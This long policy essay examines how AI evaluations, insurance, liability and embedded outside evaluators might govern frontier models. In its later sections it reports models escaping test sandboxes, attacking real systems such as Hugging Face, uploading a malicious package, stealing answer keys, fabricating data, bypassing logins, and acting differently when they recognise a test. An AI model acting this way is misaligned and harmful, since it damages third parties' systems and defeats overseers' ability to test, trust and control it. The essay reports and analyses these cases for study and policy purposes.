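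A proposal in the legal publication Lawfare would make frontier companies jointly liable for catastrophic damage beyond what one of them can pay. Suppose two such companies are called Alder and Birch, and Birch causes damage it can't fully pay for. Birch would lose no more than it would under current rules, because it can't lose more than everything it has. But Alder could now lose money through Birch's carelessness, so it would have a reason to watch Birch closely and press it to run evaluations.

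Insurance can turn a distant risk into a yearly bill. An insurer that expects to pay for accidents can charge an untested company more, inspect it, refuse to cover it, or make it pay the first part of any loss. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* cites US car insurers, which fund an institute that rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians. Cyber insurers send applicants long questionnaires about their safeguards and charge lower premiums to those with good safeguards, according to *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site.

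Insurance can also make companies less careful because somebody else will pay for the damage, a problem called moral hazard. Trout asks when an insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh it. Insurers have enforced safety codes and paid for safety research, but the legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, whose work Trout draws on, collected cases in which insurers set prices too low to win customers, or encouraged box-ticking and the hiding of information. Insurance also depends on one of the other instruments, since a company that expects no lawsuits and isn't required to insure has little reason to buy cover.

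### Government sets the risk, private bodies find the method

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a compromise between detailed regulation and self-policing in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Under their proposal, government would decide what outcome the public will tolerate and license private regulators to achieve it. Every developer would have to choose and pay one of these regulators, but could switch to another.

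For a medical chatbot, the government might decide that no more than 1 in 1,000 people who need urgent care may be told to stay at home. One private regulator might require trials with patients before every update, while another might have doctors review a sample of conversations each week. They could compete on price and convenience but not on safety, because a regulator whose clients exceeded the limit would lose its licence. A regulator could also adopt a better method without waiting for a new law, which addresses the worry about freezing immature methods.

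The scheme works best when the harm is frequent enough to measure. Alder's disaster has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, so a private regulator that did nothing would have a 98% chance of a clean record after 20 years. Hadfield and Clark also want government to assess a regulator's methods in advance and audit it afterwards. For rare disasters, government would have to rely almost entirely on these checks, and it would again need much of the expertise it had hoped to find in the market.

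A regulator that developers can choose may also become lenient to attract them. AI Frontiers similarly objects that independent verification organisations, private bodies that a government designates to assess AI systems, have no money at stake if their assessments are wrong, unlike car insurers. The market also still needs compulsion. *Both eyes open* (2023), a formal model of the scheme, assumes a government strong enough to make every company use at least one regulator before it deploys an advanced system.

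### AI insurance in 2026

Most insurers are still deciding whether to cover AI. For years they covered it by accident, because ordinary business policies didn't mention it. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares this "silent AI" cover to the "silent cyber" cover of twenty years ago, when standard policies paid for hacking losses that nobody had priced. Insurers then excluded those losses and sold separate cyber policies. AI worries them partly because it can repeat the same error many times. A badly adjusted vision system on a production line can pass thousands of faulty products before anyone notices, and each may lead to a claim.

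In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and advertising claims "arising out of" the technology. The insurer W.R. Berkley wrote a wider exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals. State regulators approved more than 80% of requests from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers for AI exclusions, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*.

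Insurers that are allowed to exclude AI from their policies do not necessarily do so. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that AIG told the Illinois regulator it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately. In Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (July 2026), an executive who helped write the standard exclusions said he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. A lawyer quoted in the same article expected rapid adoption, but thought some insurers would charge extra for the risk instead, since customers may reject a policy that excludes something they use all day.

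There is little evidence on AI-related losses. In October, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh spoke of "very limited claim activity to date" and warned that broad exclusions could create confusion (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). *Gallagher Re* describes a survey in which one in five insurance professionals said a client had suffered an AI-related loss or claim in the past year, and insurance fully covered just over half of those losses. Both accounts can be true, because one professional may have hundreds of clients.

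Insurance exclusions for AI losses don't directly encourage evaluation, because an insurer that won't pay for those losses has no reason to ask how well a company tests its AI, and the company gets no discount for testing. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) calls for US policymakers to help build a market in which insurance speeds up AI adoption.

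A few insurers already tie cover to tests. Armilla requires ongoing assessments of a model's quality, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge*. The voice company ElevenLabs got a policy for its AI agents after they went through more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures, as Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports. Most outside evaluations lack repeated testing. But AIUC-1, the certificate behind the ElevenLabs policy, requires thousands of new simulations every quarter, according to LRQA, which sells related audits.

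The company behind the certificate, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), certifies AI agents and insures them. It earns money when it approves a customer, but should lose money if it approves a bad one. This is better than having a certifier with nothing at stake, provided AIUC itself bears enough of the losses.

Competition between insurers can also lead to less auditing. Testudo planned to cover companies that use generative AI without "invasive, time-consuming audits", according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. The audits may have been unnecessary if Testudo's customers turn out to be no riskier than Armilla's, but if they are riskier, Testudo may not find out until it has sold many policies.

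Most of these products cover ordinary business losses, but there may be no insurer large enough to pay for a catastrophe. Anthropic acknowledged this when it filed to go public, according to Zeballos-Roig (2026) in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance didn't fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. In October 2025, Semafor put OpenAI's cover for emerging AI risks at up to $300 million, though accounts of the figure differed.

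Limits of that size give insurers little reason to reward work on catastrophic risk. If Alder had $300 million of cover, its insurer would pay at most $300 million towards the $40 billion disaster. At odds of 1 in 1,000 a year, the insurer's expected cost would be $300,000 a year, so it could not afford a larger annual discount for removing the risk. That discount would barely pay for the cheapest audit on the AAL scale, let alone a $20 million evaluation.

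Trout therefore argues for a narrow mandate requiring a few major developers to buy insurance against catastrophes, preferably from a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Developers could not meet the requirement by insuring themselves through a subsidiary. Dattani, Trout and a third author add that a mutual could enforce standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool their safety research. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) suggests catastrophe bonds, which pay investors interest, but investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens.

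Trout and Dattani work at AIUC, which would probably gain business from a larger AI insurance market. Under their plan, members would have far more than $300,000 a year at stake, because they would have to pay for one another's disasters. But a mutual insurer with only a few members could fail after one very large claim, and the victims would then have to turn to the government.

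## Whether present evaluations can support decisions

Legal duties, insurance discounts and certificates only help if somebody can act on what an evaluation finds. Test results can more easily justify adding a safeguard or delaying a model than releasing it, because finding a problem is more conclusive than finding none.

### A benchmark that stopped working

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 hand-validated problems, each a real fault in open-source software. A model solves a problem if its repair passes a set of automatic checks. Developers used the benchmark widely after its release in August 2024. The benchmark mattered for safety as well as marketing, because OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, includes tracking models' ability to do software work on their own.

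In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI withdrew its confidence in the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the slowdown came from the models or the problems. It audited 27.6% of the problems, choosing ones that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had checks that rejected correct repairs. OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the problems and their solutions.

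These figures imply that at least 16% of the benchmark, or about 82 problems, had faulty checks. If no repair written without seeing the answers could pass those checks, a flawless programmer would score about 84%. The real ceiling may be somewhat higher, since correct repairs sometimes pass faulty checks. Still, a regulator who had set a danger threshold at 90% might have waited for a score that only a model with memorised answers could reach. Faulty checks lower a score and leaked answers raise it, so nobody could tell from the 80.9% alone how good the model was.

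The research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI took 18 months to abandon this benchmark, one of the most closely watched in the field, and less widely used tests have presumably had less scrutiny. Nearly half of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with no evidence of construct validity.

### Models that recognise a test

Better questions and checks would not remove evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Researchers from Apollo Research and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, analysed 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, ranging from simple chats to complex tasks with software tools. Leading models were surprisingly good at telling tests from real conversations, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*.

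Longterm Wiki's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised tests 58% of the time, compared with 22% for the slightly older Claude Opus 4.1. It adds that Apollo Research could not meaningfully assess the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model recognised tests so often. A language model wrote this summary, so the exact rates may be inaccurate.

A model can recognise a test without behaving differently. The website Live in the Future reports that Claude recognised 26% of SWE-bench problems as tests without mentioning it, but that nobody had measured whether this changed its scores. When behaviour does change, it may change for the worse. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, examined the written reasoning of the model Qwen3-32B as it answered a set of safety questions. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its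 reasoning treated a request as a test of ability. Some models may therefore look more dangerous in a test than they are in use.

Evaluators also sometimes write or edit a model's earlier replies to see what it does next. The results could be invalid if the model notices. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether models can tell that their replies were written or edited by someone else.

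In August 2026 the evaluation organisation Transluce published a study of a related kind of recognition. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues varied who Claude appeared to be talking to and kept the tasks the same. They used 280 user identities in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, unknown people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields and ordinary Americans. Claude could see each user's name, email address and occupation. It then predicted its own behaviour in moral dilemmas, estimated its chance of solving hard problems, graded answers and responded to borderline requests.

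The average effects were small. When the user was a well-known person in AI, Claude's stated confidence fell by about 1.5 percentage points on both prediction tasks, and its grades fell by 0.11 points out of 10. A few names had larger effects. When the user was Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence that it would act as it had said fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. When Zhong and colleagues tried her name on 24 models from six families, 22 reported lower confidence, and the drop was statistically significant in 16.

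The models' written reasoning is more worrying, because evaluators read it to find out why a model acted as it did. The table shows how often some of the compared models mentioned who the user was or that they might be in a test.

| Model | Reasoning that mentioned the user's identity | Reasoning that mentioned a possible test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-4.6 | 64% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 7.7% |
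| Latest GPT and Claude models | Under 3% | Under 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 7.5% |

The newest GPT and Claude models rarely mentioned the user, yet their behaviour changed with the user's name. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the exception among recent models.

A shift of 1.5 points will not change a release decision, and Zhong and colleagues found nothing obviously harmful. But evaluators often fill their tests with invented people and companies, so they could miss behaviour that depends on real ones. A model may also recognise something without mentioning it, so if it writes "this may be a test" in 2% of its reasoning, evaluators learn very little about how often it recognises a test.

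### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test. SiliconANGLE reports that the models tried to get the answer key instead of solving the challenge. They escaped the isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, broke into OpenAI's research systems and then attacked Hugging Face, where they ran code on 41 production systems.

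Hugging Face had announced the intrusion the week before without knowing which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI later published a technical report on what it described as routine testing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company conceded some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

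A model that steals the answers can get full marks without solving anything, so a high score on that run would have meant little. The incident was much better evidence that the models could attack real systems. It also contributed to OpenAI's decision to delay the release of its next model, Astra, which was still on hold in late August while the company re-evaluated its safety practices.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The instructions described the test environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside firm that built the tests, had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious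 package to a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it. The first two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins.

That review missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Separately, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

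In the Mythos 5 incident, the model attacked real systems while repeatedly describing the real internet as a simulation in its reasoning. Evaluators usually worry that a model will recognise a test and behave differently, but they also need to know what it does when it mistakes real use for a test.

Anthropic changed its interpretation of the incidents within about six weeks. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing the task. To investigate, its researchers restarted the Mythos 5 run from several points and edited what the model saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made little difference to the model's actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims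 in July based on the models' written reasoning.

### What the tests before release missed

Anthropic's alignment audits before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The company had never run a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It built one after the incidents, and in that exercise Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The rate was about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

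The six runs Anthropic found among 141,006 are about 1 in 23,500, so a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had a 96% chance of missing them all. Yet the 80% figure suggests that Mythos 5's behaviour was rare mainly because the conditions for it were rare. Thinking of this one scenario would probably have helped more than running the old tests ten times as often.

Anthropic's tests did pick up a related problem, but the company didn't act on it. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with and one without extra tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure when a legitimate obstacle blocked its way. The version without the tasks did slightly worse on the alignment tests, though the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen in the past. Staff found that version much more usable, and Anthropic chose it for release. The company is now reasonably confident that removing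 the tasks was a mistake.

Confirming a difference this small takes many runs. Suppose one version misbehaves in 4% of runs and the other in 6%. Evaluators would need about 1,900 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. If the variation comes from training, the developer would also have to train each version several times. A less demanding rule would be to keep the version that looks safer until further tests make a real difference unlikely. Users would sometimes miss out on a more pleasant model for no benefit, but the developer would no longer treat an inconclusive result as permission to release the version that looks less safe.

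### Faults that testing caught in time

Present evaluations have worked in some cases, and sceptics have to account for these. For example, companies fixed faults after AISI and CAISI tested their models before release. Outsiders can't easily count such cases, since a company has little reason to publicise a fault it has already fixed.

Anthropic's incident investigation also describes some successes. In some training tasks the intended solution wasn't available, and Mythos 5 made up data, guessed passwords or bypassed logins instead. Anthropic has since fixed or removed many of these tasks, mostly because its regular monitoring of training found them.

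Tests can also show whether a repair worked. Anthropic took a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 and trained it on a wider range of alignment tasks than the released model received. It then scored how far each version twisted the evidence to justify its actions in 12 simulated scenarios, from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). The median score was 6 for the half-trained model, 4 for the released model and 2 for the copy with more alignment training.

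In another set of tests, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 tried to leave the environment it was supposed to work in 59% of the time, compared with 15% for Opus 5 and 0% for Mythos 5.1. This apparently large improvement may not carry over from simulations to real use. In Anthropic's replication of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

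Present evaluations are probably most useful for comparing versions of a model. If a test is unrealistic in the same way for two versions, evaluators can often tell which one is better without knowing how dangerous either would be in use. The comparison is unreliable if one version is better at recognising that it is being tested.

### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

A release decision depends on the absolute level of risk, which Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) tries to estimate. Its section on misalignment makes eight main claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can use covertly, and that severe, undetected misalignment that affects a model in all circumstances is very unlikely. If a model were misaligned in this way, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The report also acknowledges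 that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", according to a security blogger's post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company also disclosed that one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse had an eleven-month gap it had not noticed earlier.

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. The reviewers gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied entirely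 on the internal version of Anthropic's report, so it is better evidence about the quality of the company's argument than about the models.

A year earlier, METR (2025) had reached a similar conclusion. It agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 was low, partly because the model's capabilities were limited, but thought that Anthropic's tests could in theory miss misaligned reasoning. Models have since become much more capable. By June, METR (2026) had found that AI agents inside AI companies could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check.

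As models improve, it gets harder to argue that they can't do much harm. To keep releasing them, developers will have to rely more on evidence that the models behave well and that the safeguards work, which METR found inadequate. If the next few models gain abilities as quickly as the last few, evidence good enough to justify a release today could be too weak within a year.

METR's second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was published in November and concerned AI systems that automate AI research. Drawing on extensive non-public data, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic's best task-based tests of the ability to automate AI research had saturated, meaning the models scored too close to the maximum for the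 tests to measure further progress. A developer can't rely on a threshold to trigger action if competent people disagree about whether a model has crossed it.

Before Mythos 5.1's release, METR (2026) made a preliminary assessment of the model's ability to do AI research. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also ran a few of its own tests over ten working days.

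### How much a clean result should reassure anyone

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist read Anthropic's published safety evidence on Claude Opus 4 and asked whether the evidence would have looked any different if the model had been deceptive. Nostalgebraist strongly doubted that the model was deceptive, but said that very little of this doubt came from Anthropic's document.

Suppose, for illustration, that evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden fault, and that a sound model always passes their tests. If the tests miss 80% of such faults, a pass lowers the chance only to about 8%. If they miss 10%, a pass lowers it to about 1%. The evaluation report could look identical in both cases, so readers need to know the miss rate to judge how much a pass should reassure them.

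A failed test can also mislead. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a fault, the tests catch only 20% of faults, and a sound model fails them 5% of the time. A failure then raises the chance of a fault to about 31%. That would justify more testing and a safeguard that takes little effort, but probably not abandoning the model. Evaluators can be more certain when the model has carried out a dangerous task, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face.

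| Decision | What evaluators need to show | Whether they can show it now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add a cheap safeguard | A serious fault is reasonably likely | Usually |
| Delay or halt a model | A serious danger is present | Often, once they have reproduced it |
| Release a model with limited capabilities | The model could not do great harm even if it had a hidden fault | Sometimes, for harms that they can define well |
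| Release a model that could do great harm | Serious faults are absent, or safeguards would contain them | Not yet with confidence |

Many models used by ordinary firms belong in the third row, so the weakness of present tests does not justify a hospital skipping its own tests. The most capable models are moving into the last row, where a test that finds no danger is weak grounds for release.

### A result that would settle the dispute

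Researchers could measure the miss rate with a blind trial. One team would make 120 altered copies of a capable model and plant a serious hidden fault in 60 of them. A separate team of evaluators, with good access and plenty of time, would try to identify the faulty copies without knowing how many there were. If they found all 60 and raised few false alarms, the 3/n bound would put their miss rate for faults of that kind below about 5%. If they found only 30, a clean report on a commercial model would be weak evidence that it had no such fault.

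Anthropic has done something similar on a small scale. It trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 to cheat for higher scores, then ran it in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. The variant carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary Claude models in the comparison did. This makes the ordinary models' results more informative, because the test can evidently detect at least one kind of bad model. But Anthropic's researchers knew which model they had trained to cheat, and a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

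Evaluators would therefore also have to make forecasts about real models. Before each release, they would publish how often they expected the model to take certain harmful actions once deployed, and a year later somebody with access to the logs would count how often it had. Catastrophes would be too rare to check this way, but unauthorised access, deleted files and attempts to get around restrictions would happen often enough.

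If evaluators did well in blind trials and their forecasts held up for several generations of models, including models that recognise when they are being tested, developers could reasonably treat a clean result as grounds for release. If evaluators kept missing planted faults despite full access, the sceptics would be right, and regulators would have to require safeguards that would contain even a misaligned model and hold back any model too capable for those safeguards.

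## Whether evaluators inside a company can stay independent

Blind trials and yearly forecasts require people who can see a developer's models and logs, and the developer decides whom to admit. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to admit a few outside evaluators. A regulator or insurer who reads these evaluators' reports needs to know whether they could and would have published something damaging. What they can publish depends mostly on their contracts, while their willingness to publish it depends on money, friendships and the fear of losing access.

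### From approval to redaction

Until recently, a developer could block a report. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with outside testers. Testers needed OpenAI's written approval to publish, and the contract terms were confidential.

METR still worked under a similar arrangement when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post, with an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material. METR changed none of its conclusions, but it warned that OpenAI could legally have blocked any based on non-public information, so readers should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight (METR, 2026).

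The same post contains a good argument for placing evaluators inside the company. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on tests and concealed misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways, and METR took some comfort from OpenAI having noticed. If a later model misbehaved much less, it might be safer, or it might have learned to evade the company's monitors. METR thought nobody could tell which from a traditional pre-release test.

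### The agreements of autumn 2026

Anthropic announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture on 18 September. On 15 October it said that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access, and that Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, puts the METR team at six people. A month later OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models.

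The table compares three of these agreements. The terms come mainly from the evaluators' own announcements, including Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Comparable to an employee's | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and many transcripts |
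| Redaction | Anthropic may remove non-public information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | OpenAI may request removal of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What evaluators may reveal about limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether their findings depended on it | Their working conditions and how redactions affect their conclusions | Which requests OpenAI declined and how this affected their conclusions |

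OpenAI's agreements also bar Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though Transluce will see at least one such model. Transluce's complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The publication ban leaves a serious gap, because an unreleased model took part in the Hugging Face attack. If Transluce found similar behaviour in another unreleased model, it could not tell the public.

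Apollo Research may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from gossip, but it also restricts what Apollo can report. If an engineer mentions that nobody reads the monitor's alarms at weekends, Apollo needs the company's confirmation or records that prove it before publishing that. Apollo can still tell readers if OpenAI declines to confirm something.

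METR's work at OpenAI begins with the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model receives rewards for good results. METR will choose its own questions within that run. Goodfire's main audience, by contrast, is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may be useful, but it is probably better counted as help for OpenAI's safety team than as an outside check.

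All four of OpenAI's agreements concern alignment, safeguards and monitoring, so they cover only part of a broad evaluation.

### The right to publish the limits of one's own work

Under the terms of its pilot, Apollo Research may publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. It calls this right "meta-transparency" and regards it as essential to the pilot.

Suppose Apollo asked OpenAI for two million internal logs, received 10,000 and found no sign in them that a model had worked against its developers. Without the right to disclose what OpenAI had refused to share, Apollo might have to report only that finding. If it could also say that it had read 0.5% of the logs it requested and that OpenAI had refused the rest, an insurer would give the finding much less weight.

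The right is limited because readers learn that something is missing but not what. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that a company that reserves a right to redact in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, expects companies to choose what to remove for commercial and political reasons.

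Chiodo's position is too strict for trade secrets and for details that would help criminals. Edwards's worry is harder to dismiss, because the company decides whether its own reason is good enough. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, but both are part of the OpenAI organisation. An arbitrator whom both parties had chosen in advance could better judge whether information is a real secret or just embarrassing.

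Delaying publication can also reduce a finding's effect. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published. This is sensible when the finding is a security hole that criminals could use, but the delay mostly protects the company when the finding is that staff ignore a safety policy.

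### The first result from inside Anthropic

On 5 November, METR published its first high-access findings about Anthropic, from a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to AP's (2026) summary, Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders cannot check whether they would have interpreted it differently.

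Readers still learned something they could not have got from Anthropic alone. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made its research much faster but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR used the private figures to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was accurate, but "about two" would have given readers a better idea of the speedup.

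Deeper access may lead to more redaction, because a company has more to hide from its rivals when an evaluator has seen more of it. Earlier in the year, METR had assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI with less access. METR said in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, except where noted, the companies had withheld nothing further that mattered to its conclusions. The two studies covered different subjects, so the comparison is only suggestive.

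Some evidence suggests that access has not made METR timid. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model, and the sample was too small and the questions too coarse. Anthropic gave METR more access five months later. That is encouraging, though METR wrote the review before any of its staff had desks at the company.

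### Whether OpenAI kept Sam Altman's promise

On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Mowshowitz argues that the November agreements do not meet this commitment. He still welcomes them, because OpenAI signed voluntarily and he considers the partners credible. But it bothers him that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord without mentioning Altman's stronger promise. This looks to him like a retreat, although he hopes the pilot will lead to something better.

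Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, the messaging tool staff use to discuss their work. Apollo's evaluators may talk freely only to employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches them, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

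OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the list.

Mowshowitz is right so far on the narrow question of whether OpenAI has kept the promise, because Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's reply is about the future, and it can soon be checked, since Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027.

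By December the pilot was in trouble. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Mark Chen called this a mischaracterisation of the initial access the company had intended to give, and that he was disappointed Apollo had tried to influence a decision while talks continued. Nightingale's researchers judged the access insufficient to assess the claims Apollo was supposed to examine. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that Apollo had already said the original terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

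The talks were still going on in early December, so the scope may yet widen. The public learned of the problem within three weeks of the announcement, but might never have learned of it if the contract's terms had been confidential. Still, publicity is Apollo's only means of pressure. It can't compel OpenAI to share a file, and each complaint makes it less welcome at OpenAI.

### Friends, former colleagues and business partners

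Evaluators may also go easy on a company because they like the people there. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors get a badge and a desk, enjoy the staff drinks on Friday night and then find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

Embedded bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent for embedded AI evaluators, have not always stayed independent. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to examine why its supervisors had missed so much before the financial crisis. Beim found that they deferred too readily to the banks where they worked. One employee told him that he had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. Those supervisors had legal powers and a public salary, so AI evaluators with neither are unlikely to be immune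 to capture.

Keeping evaluators away from staff would be a poor remedy. Chiodo himself says that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are as useless as none if nobody explains where to look. OpenAI's approved list probably reduces the risk that evaluators befriend staff, but it also makes a worried engineer less likely to point out a problem. Rotating evaluators every year and having a fresh team review their conclusions would limit capture with less loss of information.

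Many of these people already knew one another. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, used to work at OpenAI. Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research before he joined OpenAI. The field is small, and an evaluator who had never met anyone at a leading developer would probably lack the skill to evaluate one. The prospect of a future job at a developer is more worrying than a past job there, because it gives an evaluator a reason to please the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, and Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess.

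Shared beliefs are harder to disclose than financial ties. Many evaluators and many safety staff at developers belong to the same community, whose members worry about AI escaping human control. An evaluator might be lenient towards a company that seems to share this worry. The same beliefs could also make evaluators too ready to see danger, so the direction of the bias is unclear. Either way, people who think alike may overlook the same things, which is a good reason to admit a few evaluators who think the catastrophic risks are overstated.

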